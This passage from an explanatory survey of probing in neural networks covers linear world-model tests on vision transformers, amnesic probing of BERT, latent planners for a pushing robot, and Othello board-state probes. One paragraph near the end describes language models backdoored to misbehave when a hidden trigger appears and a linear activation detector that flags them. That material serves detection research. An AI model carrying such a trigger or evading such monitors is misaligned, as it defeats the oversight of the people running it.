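The second test, *spectral concentration*, takes as many leading components as there are factors, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each component's variance that is linear in the factors. This shows whether the factors lie along the leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions carry. The third test trains a probe under one condition, such as one style of drawing, and scores it under another.

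### A simulation where the answer is known

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a network whose factors they controlled. They drew two factors at random from a square, turned them into 256 numbers using cosines with random frequencies, and fed these to a small network. They left one version of the network at its random initial weights and trained another, together with a linear readout, to output the two factors.

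The untrained network's forward R² rose with its width and was close to 1 by about 100 units, so a linear probe read the factors from it as well as from the trained network. But its reverse R² levelled off at about 0.2, while the theory predicts a fall toward zero as the part unrelated to the factors grows. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this difference to the limited width of real networks. The network's input, a set of 256 cosines, may be part of the reason, because a linear function of the factors already explains 24.5% of its variance.

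Training alone did not produce a linear world model. With 1,024 units, both trained networks had a forward R² of 1.000, but the reverse R² was 0.7841 for ordinary training and 0.9935 for training with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues propose that a readout needs large weights to recover a factor from a direction with little variance. If the factor changes the activations by only 0.01, for example, the readout has to multiply by 100. Weight decay discourages such large weights, so training moves the factors into the directions that vary most. In the network with weight decay, the two leading components carried 99.57% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the untrained network.

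Kutluozen and colleagues plotted the two decoded factors against the largest direction that the probe did not use. The plot was a flat sheet for the network with weight decay and a saddle for the untrained one. The square of factors is intact in both cases, but in the untrained network it is bent through directions that a linear probe does not use.

The other two tests worked less well on wide networks. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with 4 units to 0.71 with 1,024. The transfer test in the simulation trained the probe on factors near the centre of the square and scored it on factors near the edge. At large widths, the untrained network did nearly as well as the trained one. Only the tests that measure variance, such as the reverse R², distinguished the trained and untrained networks at every width.

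### Trained vision models

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each scene is drawn in both an underwater and a Wild West style with the same layout, and there are 10,000 pictures per style. The factors are the 12 numbers that give the positions of the people and animals. They tested six vision transformers. Three sizes of DINOv3 and one of its predecessor, DINOv2, learn from pictures without labels. DeiT learns to classify labelled pictures, and CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. Each network has an untrained twin with the same design and random weights. They also tested ResNet-50, an older type of vision network, but left it out of their counts because the random version needs statistics that have to be computed from the data.

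In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the trained network and the second is for the untrained one. The last column shows the correlation between the true positions and the predictions of a probe trained on the other style.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Reverse R² as share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
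| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
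| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

All six trained transformers have a forward R² above 0.85, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence that the networks represent position. But the positions account for only 17% to 26% of the variance in the activations, so none of the networks is close to being a linear world model of the positions. Kutluozen and colleagues find that their reverse R² is well above that of random features but far below that of the simulated network with weight decay. In the larger DINOv3 models, the positions can be read out slightly more accurately but account for less of the variance. This makes sense for a network that serves many purposes, since the positions are only a small part of the information it might need.

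The untrained transformers' forward scores are lower than the theorem might suggest, so random features alone don't explain the trained networks' success at these sizes. But how much lower depends on the probe. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the untrained DINOv3 base model had a forward R² of 0.33, which doubled to 0.66 when Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty on held-out parts of the training data. Untrained activations have 14 to 29 times less variance than trained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read them. Using the same probe settings for both can therefore make an untrained baseline look weak.

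ResNet-50 shows more directly how a forward score can mislead, since the untrained version scored 0.95 and the trained one 0.93. Kutluozen and colleagues got a still higher forward R² of 0.995 when they ran the same tests on the raw pixels, reduced to 32 by 32 in three colours. Each figure in these scenes stays within its own lane, so a weighted sum of that lane's pixels probably tracks the figure's position quite well.

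The pixel results also weaken the comparison with untrained networks on the reverse test. The pixels had an R² of 0.166 and a share of the ceiling of 0.42, higher than any of the six transformers in the table, although DINOv3 base reached 0.47 when Kutluozen and colleagues averaged its activations over the patches of the picture. The large gap between trained and untrained transformers shows that training affects the form of the activations. But an untrained transformer makes the positions much harder to read than they were in the picture, and training may partly work by avoiding or undoing this.

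Kutluozen and colleagues consider the transfer between styles their strongest sign that the networks learned position as such. Using patch averages from DINOv3 base and the fixed penalty, they found a correlation of 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For the untrained version, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the gap stayed at about 0.4. This shows that some of the learned directions work in both styles. But the probe on the trained network also lost a lot of accuracy, so the constant gap doesn't mean that it transferred cleanly. Even after the researchers rescaled the predictions to fit the new style, a probe on the model's summary activations explained only 16% of the variance in the positions in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other. For CLIP, a probe on the untrained network transferred nearly as well as one on the trained network.

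### When an untrained network passes the reverse test

The reverse test gave the opposite result on some simpler pictures. Kutluozen and colleagues used three standard collections of pictures, each showing one object against a plain background. On one of these, 3D Shapes, the forward R² was 0.96 for both the trained and the untrained DINOv3 base model, but the reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. In pictures this simple, a few factors such as size and colour cause most of the differences between pixels, and the reverse R² of the raw pixels is 0.84. An untrained network that does little to its input therefore scores highly.

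This is why Kutluozen and colleagues call their tests necessary conditions only. A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but a high score doesn't establish that a network learned one. The result may also depend on how the researcher encodes the factors. When they encoded the cyclic factors in 3D Shapes, such as hue, as points on a circle, the trained DINOv3 model scored 0.559 lower than the untrained one. When they used plain numbers, it scored 0.075 higher. The difference between the trained and untrained models changed sign in this way for two of the six pairings of a transformer with a simple dataset.

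Results on photographs were more like those on SVG-World. Kutluozen and colleagues used 20,000 pictures of celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no attributes as the factors. The trained DINOv3 and CLIP models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, while their untrained versions reached 7% to 11%. The forward R² was only about 0.4 for the trained networks, so even the ordinary probe left most of the variation in the attributes unexplained.

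Kutluozen and colleagues argue that the share of variance the factors take up matters, because the structure a probe ignores can govern how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs or when someone intervenes on the probed direction. They expect such interventions to work on familiar inputs and to get worse on others, but they haven't tested this. A direction that varies little can still be important, because a later layer can give it a large weight. The simulated network without weight decay output both factors perfectly with a reverse R² of 0.78. The reverse test is therefore better evidence of how prominent the factors are in a layer than of whether the network represents them.

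### When a linear test misses structure that is there

The reverse R² and spectral concentration can also be low for a network that encodes a factor perfectly. Suppose a picture contains an arrow that can point in any direction, and a layer stores its angle as a point on a circle, given by the angle's cosine and sine. These two numbers determine the angle exactly. But a linear probe that predicts the angle as a number from 0 to 360 degrees has a forward R² of only 0.61, and the reverse R² is 0.30. If the researcher instead describes the angle by its cosine and sine, both scores become 1, although nothing in the network has changed. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that a factor faithfully encoded on a curved surface scores low, and suggest adding measures that can detect curved encodings.

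Networks seem to use such codes. Lee and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, numbers arranged along a spiral in language models doing addition, and a word's position encoded in concentric layers in a recurrent network. They also cite a 2021 study by White and colleagues, whose nonlinear probe recovered grammatical trees more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

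A linear probe can fail even when the activations are an exact linear function of the factors. This happens under *superposition*, when a layer stores more factors than it has activations. Suppose two activations store three independent factors along three directions, 120 degrees apart. The reverse R² is 1, since the factors determine the activations linearly. But two numbers can't hold three independent quantities without overlap, so the forward R² is at most 0.67 for each factor. If only one factor is active at a time, a nonlinear probe can still identify it from the direction of the activations. This layer also meets Kutluozen and colleagues' definition with no remainder, even though they describe it as stricter than linear readability. Researchers therefore need both the forward and reverse scores.

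These cases make the linear representation hypothesis hard to test as a general claim. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. The circular and spiral codes count against the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers specify the model, layer, exact feature, data and tolerated error for every claim. One study of language models found that a linear function maps a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive, so "relations are linear" would be too broad a claim even for a single model.

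Lee and colleagues also ask researchers to say whether a claim is about the formation of a representation or its use. A linear probe provides evidence only about formation, however high its score, and a claim about use needs an intervention.

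## Information that is present but not used: sentence inference and a simulated pushing robot

A network may keep information that its task never requires. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data in which a chosen grammatical property could not help with the task, then probing for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which the network must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Someone slept" follows from "A man slept on the train".

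They started from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs, and kept only the 69,652 pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. If every sentence has the same tense, knowing the tense can't help a network choose among the three answers. They built a second set in which every subject is singular (102,452 pairs) and a third in which every object is singular (43,178 pairs). For each set, they also trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs, in which the property varies.

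The networks were older designs than the transformer. One adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The others are LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions and reduce their running states to a single vector by taking the average, the largest values or the last state. After training each network, Ravichander and colleagues froze it, gave it sentences with each value of the property, and trained a probe with 200 hidden units to tell the two kinds apart. No word that marks the property appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising that "walked" is a past tense. Guessing would score 50%.

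| Network | Tense: varied / constant (%) | Subject number: varied / constant (%) | Object number: varied / constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.36 / 82.20 | 76.55 / 75.69 | 75.49 / 74.38 |
| LSTM, average | 82.93 / 82.79 | 79.53 / 78.81 | 76.11 / 75.48 |
| LSTM, largest values | 81.14 / 81.04 | 78.56 / 79.51 | 74.79 / 72.44 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.43 / 78.44 | 81.52 / 78.90 | 72.65 / 72.82 |

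The two figures in a cell never differ by more than 2.7 points. Probes detect tense about as well in networks that could gain nothing from it as in networks trained on mixed tenses, so a score of 80% can't show that a network relies on tense.

Much of the information came from the word vectors. All these networks started with GloVe vectors, pretrained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40% for the averaging LSTM. Even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether tense had varied in training (63.75%) or not (63.07%).

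The filtering probably let through some sentences of the other kind, because the rules for detecting tense and number agree with the labels of the standard probing benchmark on only 88% to 89% of sentences. An artificial task avoids this problem. Its "sentences" are strings of the letters a and b, and the hypothesis follows from the premise if both begin with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a letter c after the first position in a random half of the strings. The c is irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance.

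They repeated this with networks of 10 to 600 units. The smaller networks did the task equally well, but the probe detected the c less accurately in them. A large network seems to keep information that training doesn't push it to discard. Later networks do this too. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes can recover phonetic features from the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, and the speaker's identity from the top layers of one tuned to transcribe speech, although neither contributes much to what those layers contain.

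### Erasing a property from BERT

Retraining a network on filtered data shows what information it could have used. To find out what a trained network actually uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased a property from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020).

Suppose a linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes the weighted sum w·h from the activations h. To erase what this probe reads, subtract the part of h that lies along w:

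h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the weighted sum is 4 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), whose weighted sum is 0. The weighted sum becomes 0 for every word, so the probe can no longer distinguish between them. A new probe may still find the property along a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained a second probe on the altered activations, removed its direction as well, and continued until a new linear probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. Each round of this procedure, called *iterative nullspace projection*, removes up to one direction per label, so a property with 45 labels can require removing hundreds of directions.

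Any large change to the activations could harm word prediction, so the experiment includes two controls. One removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. The other gives BERT the correct labels for the removed property as extra inputs and retrains only its word-prediction step. If word prediction got worse because the property was missing, the labels should restore it.

These results are for the final layer when BERT can see the word it has to predict. Before any removal, it predicted that word correctly about 94% of the time.

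| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | With labels given back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
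| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

A probe can tell where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Erasing information about broad parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than erasing random directions did.

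The kinds of mistakes BERT made are more informative than its overall accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, and then erased information about broad parts of speech, its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate", "of" with "say" and "a" with "final". We would expect this if BERT uses parts of speech to decide that a gap needs a grammatical word.

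Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no relation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, because a rank correlation across six items has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The size of the damage may also have a simpler explanation, since in the table it follows the number of removed directions exactly. Elazar and colleagues avoid ranking the properties by importance because the number of removed directions differs between them. The phrase boundaries are better evidence against equating accuracy with use, because the probe did well on them and removing them did no damage.

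Even that result applies only to the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and erased phrase boundaries from earlier layers, word prediction worsened most at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends. BERT may use this information in its middle layers but no longer use it by the final layer.

### What the erasure misses and what it damages

Repeated projection removes only what a linear probe can find. In the plain code for two bits, there would be nothing about XOR for it to erase, although a later layer could still compute XOR. Elazar and colleagues found signs of such leftover information in BERT. After they erased the broad parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered them with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal.

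The procedure can also remove too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tests it on a text classifier that, by design, doesn't use the property being erased. Erasing the property should have had no effect, but each probe also picked up some features from the classifier's own task, and enough rounds of removal destroyed all the features the classifier needed. An amnesic test would have wrongly indicated that the classifier used the property. The paper also finds that stopping as soon as performance drops can make a classifier rely more on the unwanted property.

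Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for three properties with two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average activation of words with that label to the average activation of all other words. LEACE also removes about one direction per label, and its designers proved that it leaves no linear information about the property. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after the property was removed, followed by its accuracy after the same number of random directions were removed.

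| Property removed | Repeated projection (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 86.82 / 93.71 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.60 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 70.96 / 94.01 |
| Broad part of speech | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With repeated projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so by Elazar and colleagues' standard there was no evidence that BERT used those two. This is unsurprising, since the procedure applied 779 and 765 projections to activations with only 768 entries. With the gentler methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, and giving back the correct labels restored accuracy to about 97%.

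BERT therefore seems to use these properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. The performance drop from erasing grammatical relations shrinks from 87 points to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the phrase-boundary data, so they didn't test the clearest case of unused information with the new methods.

### How probes count as evidence now

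Researchers have since treated it as settled that a probe can read information a network doesn't use, and Barez and colleagues, including Elazar, build this into their advice. They accept a successful probe as evidence that information is present, as a way to compare layers, and as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses, but not as evidence that the network uses the information or that a system is safe. A study that relies on probes alone doesn't meet their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain how a network computes its output.

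A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network lacks the information. Ravichander and colleagues thought that a negative result could mean more than a positive one, and Elazar and colleagues wrote that a network can't use information that a probe reads no better than chance. But that holds only if the probe can read everything the network can. Barez and colleagues advise against concluding from a low score that a property is absent. They add that if a network behaves the same after information is erased, this does not prove that it wasn't using the information, because it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way.

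They therefore recommend following a probe with an intervention. A researcher can erase the property, or copy the part of the activations that the probe reads on one input into the network's run on another input and check whether the output changes accordingly. Experiments on a network trained on Othello moves similarly overwrite its record of the board. But interventions can also mislead if the method for matching a network to an algorithm is flexible enough.

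*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small networks trained on strings of nested brackets. Linear probes could read the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets and which open bracket must close next. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that must close next caused performance to collapse. The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable, because one intervention erases directions and the other cuts off a source of information.

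*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features of which few are active at once, to compare the features the probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's answer. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the features that appeared on both lists changed the model's answer up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

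Whether a model uses the information a probe finds matters less when the purpose is detection, because a monitor can rely on a signal that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. A simple linear detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. It was built from activations recorded when the model answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous.

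### A planner that reads only distances

Researchers have to work out how later stages of BERT read its activations, but in some robot-planning systems, engineers choose the component that reads the activations. These systems contain a learned simulator, often called a world model, which predicts how an action will change the scene. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang probed two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong and found that linear probes could read the objects' positions. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions also changed the simulators' predictions. This is evidence that the simulators use the position information, but it doesn't show whether a planner can use it well.

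Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, studied this with PushT, a simulation in which an agent pushes a block to a target position and angle. An encoder turns each picture of the scene into 192 activations, and a predictor estimates the activations that a sequence of actions would lead to. The planner starts with 300 random action sequences and scores each one by the squared distance between its predicted final activations z and the activations g of a picture of the goal:

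cost = (z₁ − g₁)² + (z₂ − g₂)² + … + (z₁₉₂ − g₁₉₂)²

It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, draws new ones like them, and repeats the process 30 times.

A linear probe can weight each activation differently, but this planner weights them all equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two activations. The first is the block's distance from the goal in centimetres, and the second reflects something irrelevant to the task. The goal's activations are (0, 0). Plan A leaves the block 1 cm away, with activations (1, 5), and plan B leaves it 3 cm away, with activations (3, 0). A probe can read the distance perfectly from the first activation. But the planner adds up the squared differences from the goal's activations, which gives 26 for plan A and 9 for plan B, so it chooses plan B even though plan A leaves the block closer to the goal.

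Wang and colleagues changed how the simulator was trained but not the planner. Their baseline, LeWM, learns to predict the next activations, with a penalty that keeps them spread out. Without that penalty, the encoder can make prediction easy by giving nearly every picture the same activations. The version without the penalty succeeded in 2% of attempts, and the probes failed on it too.

The other variants keep the penalty and add small networks during training, and Wang and colleagues discard these networks before planning. In the inverse-only variant, the added network predicts which action led from one set of activations to the next. DA-LeWM also has a network that uses the current activations and those of the goal to predict which action a demonstrator took. A fourth variant adds estimates of reward and future value, but these used the wrong simulator coordinates, so it isn't a fair test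 of adding them.

| Variant | Probe R², physical state | Probe R², last action | Plan ranking correlation | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM (baseline) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.280 | 49.3 ± 12.2 |
| Inverse-only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.420 | 64.0 ± 7.2 |
| All added networks | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.410 | 71.3 ± 4.2 |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.412 | 92.7 ± 1.2 |

Linear probes read the physical state equally well from all four variants, but the success rate nearly doubled. Wang and colleagues tested the distances instead, using a plan ranking correlation they call Plan-Real Spearman. For each of 30 start-goal pairs, they drew 64 random plans, ranked them by the planner's cost, ran them in the simulation and ranked them again by the true final state's distance from the goal.

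This diagnostic separated the baseline from the three better variants but did not order those three by success rate. Inverse-only had the highest correlation and the lowest success rate among them. In the last round of the search, when only the best plans remained and all were similar, the planner's ranking was almost unrelated to the true one in every variant, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.04. So the diagnostic can't explain why DA-LeWM beat inverse-only by almost 29 points.

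Wang and colleagues' analysis helps explain why similar plans are hard to rank. Suppose that distances between activations are always between μ and L times the true distances, and that the predictor's final activations are off by at most ε. If plans i and j end at true distances cᵢ and cⱼ from the goal, the planner is certain to prefer i when

μ cⱼ > L cᵢ + 2ε

For example, if μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, the planner is certain to rank a plan that ends 2 cm from the goal ahead of another only if the other ends more than 5 cm away. It could rank plans that end 2 cm and 3 cm away in either order. A linear probe on the encoder's activations measures neither the stretching of distances nor the predictor's errors. The probes read activations that the encoder computed from real pictures, while the planner compares predicted ones, so some of the difference in success may come from the predictor.

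Wang and colleagues averaged each success rate over three evaluation seeds of 50 attempts, all from a single training run of each variant. The ± figures therefore measure variation between sets of attempts, not between training runs started from different random weights. A second training run of DA-LeWM gave a similar plan ranking correlation, 0.436, but they don't report its success rate. All four variants had also made only one pass through the training data. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for LeWM, so most of the 43-point gap reflects how early in training the distances became useful to the planner.

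## The board state inside a network trained on Othello moves

The encoder in PushT receives a picture of the block, so it isn't surprising that probes can find the block's position in the encoder's activations. Othello is a harder test, because researchers can train a network on lists of moves that never show the board. A short program can replay any list and find every disc's position, so the probes have exact labels.

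Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Those discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move must pass. Discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per token to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. Each token begins with a random list of numbers, so the untrained model has no information that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board.

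One version of the network learned from 20 million synthetic games, in which every move was a random choice among the legal ones. Another learned from about 140,000 championship games. On unseen games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all, but it could have memorised common sequences. Li and colleagues therefore trained another copy on 20 million synthetic games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Although a quarter of the game tree was missing from its training data, this copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

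### Probing for the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white, using the activations at the latest move. One kind of probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of squares they got wrong:

| Probe | Training of the network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
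| Linear | Championship games | 24.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Linear | Synthetic games | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Hidden layer | None | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Hidden layer | Championship games | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Hidden layer | Synthetic games | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Whether a square is occupied follows directly from the list of moves. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token appears in the list, and counting a token's appearances is a linear operation. This may explain why even the linear probes on the untrained network did better than always answering "empty", which is wrong for 47% of squares. A probe that knew which squares were occupied but guessed the colour at random would be wrong for half of the 47%, or 23.5%. The linear probes on the trained networks did at most about three percentage points better.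 So only the colour of the discs tests whether the network has worked out the board, and the linear probes could barely read it.

Probes with a hidden layer could recover the board state. Their error fell to 1.7% on the network trained on synthetic games but stayed above 25% on an untrained network, so the probes were not simply reconstructing the board from the moves on their own. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way".

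### Overwriting a disc

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed one disc in the activations during a run. Suppose E6 is white and they want the network to continue as if it were black. They keep the probe's weights fixed and adjust the activations x a little at a time, in the direction that makes the probe's answer closer to the altered board:

x′ = x − η × (gradient of the probe's loss on the altered board)

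where η is a small step size. They then let the network compute the next layer, adjust the activations there in the same way, and continue to the last layer.

If the altered board has N legal moves, the error count is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. A single wrong move therefore counts as two errors. In 1,000 test positions, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

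Another 1,000 test boards could not arise from legal play, so they could not have appeared in training. On these boards, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest result in the 2022 experiment, because a network that had only memorised which moves tend to follow which others would not be expected to give the right answers for an impossible board.

Editing a single layer worked less well. The activations for earlier moves still reflect the original board, and later layers can copy that information back. Editing the last five layers worked best. Editing earlier layers disturbed activations that didn't yet encode the board reliably, while editing only the last few left the network too little computation to adjust its predictions.

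Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They edited each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the examples they show from the network trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which is plausible because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

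### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the network trained on synthetic games with each disc labelled "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". A linear probe with these labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe with the old labels and 98.7% for a probe with a hidden layer.

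The two sets of labels are related by XOR. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and b be 1 if black is about to move. The disc is black when m and b are equal and white when they differ. If the activations hold m and b separately, they are like the plain code (a, b). These linear probes are essentially logistic regression, which gets no usable information from that code about the XOR of two independent fair bits. A linear probe could then do no better than find the occupied squares and guess their colours, for an error of about 23.5%. The probes on the trained networks came close to this error, and may have done slightly better because the four combinations of m and b aren't equally common in real games. A hidden layer can compute XOR, which would explain why the larger probes succeeded with the old labels.

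The poor result in 2022 was therefore due to the labels the probe was trained to predict. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem natural to a person watching the game, but the rules are the same for both players and depend only on whose turn it is. Their example is a network that computes gravitational force. If one of its units holds the squared distance between two objects, that unit represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, which Newton's law uses, linearly.

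This freedom also means that a researcher who tries enough sets of labels may find one that a linear probe happens to fit. An intervention guards against this. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc by adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer, with no step-by-step search. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the 2022 method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73 and 0.11.

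They also traced how the network finds the empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares have been played. Their output for a square points almost opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 would be exactly opposite. Right after these heads, the probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, as we would expect if the network computes the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

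### A definition of a world model

In 2025, Li and colleagues formalized the logic of such experiments in a definition. The network is a function f from inputs X to outputs Y, and its activations Z divide it into an earlier part f₁ and a later part f₂. They add a space W, the world that produced the data through an observation function α, and a space M, the proposed model, which is a simplified description of that world. The table applies their symbols to Othello and to one of their own examples, a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single unit that tracked whether the review was positive.

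| Symbol | Meaning | Othello | Review network |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The world | A game in progress | Reviewers and their feelings |
| α: W → X | Observation | Writing down the moves | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X | Input | List of moves | Text so far |
| f₁: X → Z | Earlier part of the network | Layers up to the one probed | Most of the network |
| Z | Activations | Activations at that layer | Activations of the units |
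| f₂: Z → Y | Later part of the network | Remaining layers | Final calculations |
| Y | Output | Probability of each next move | Next character |
| M | Model | Each square: mine, yours or empty | Reviewer's sentiment |
| φ₁: W → M | Simplifying the world | Looking at the board | A person judging the sentiment |
| g: Z → M | Reading the activations | A linear probe | Reading one unit |

In a diagram, X, Z and Y form a row, with arrows from X to Z to Y. W and M lie below them. One arrow goes up from W to X, one goes down from Z to M, and one goes from W straight to M. There are then two routes from the world to the model. The direct one is φ₁. The other goes through the data and the network. The activations contain a world model when both routes always end in the same place:

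g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w) for every state w of the world

For Othello, this means that the probe's reading of the activations matches the real board. An approximate match is enough in practice, because few networks are perfect.

Li and colleagues require both g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher names in advance. Otherwise, we could choose any function g of the activations and define φ₁ as whatever results from following the longer route, and the equation would hold by construction. The class for g might be linear functions, single units or small networks, and the class for φ₁ might be judgements that a person can easily make, though Li and colleagues admit that this second class is vague.

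The model must be **learned**, meaning it isn't already readable from the input. No simple function h from X to M can satisfy h(x) = g(f₁(x)) for every input x. If linear probes can recover the model from the activations, they must fail to recover it from the input.

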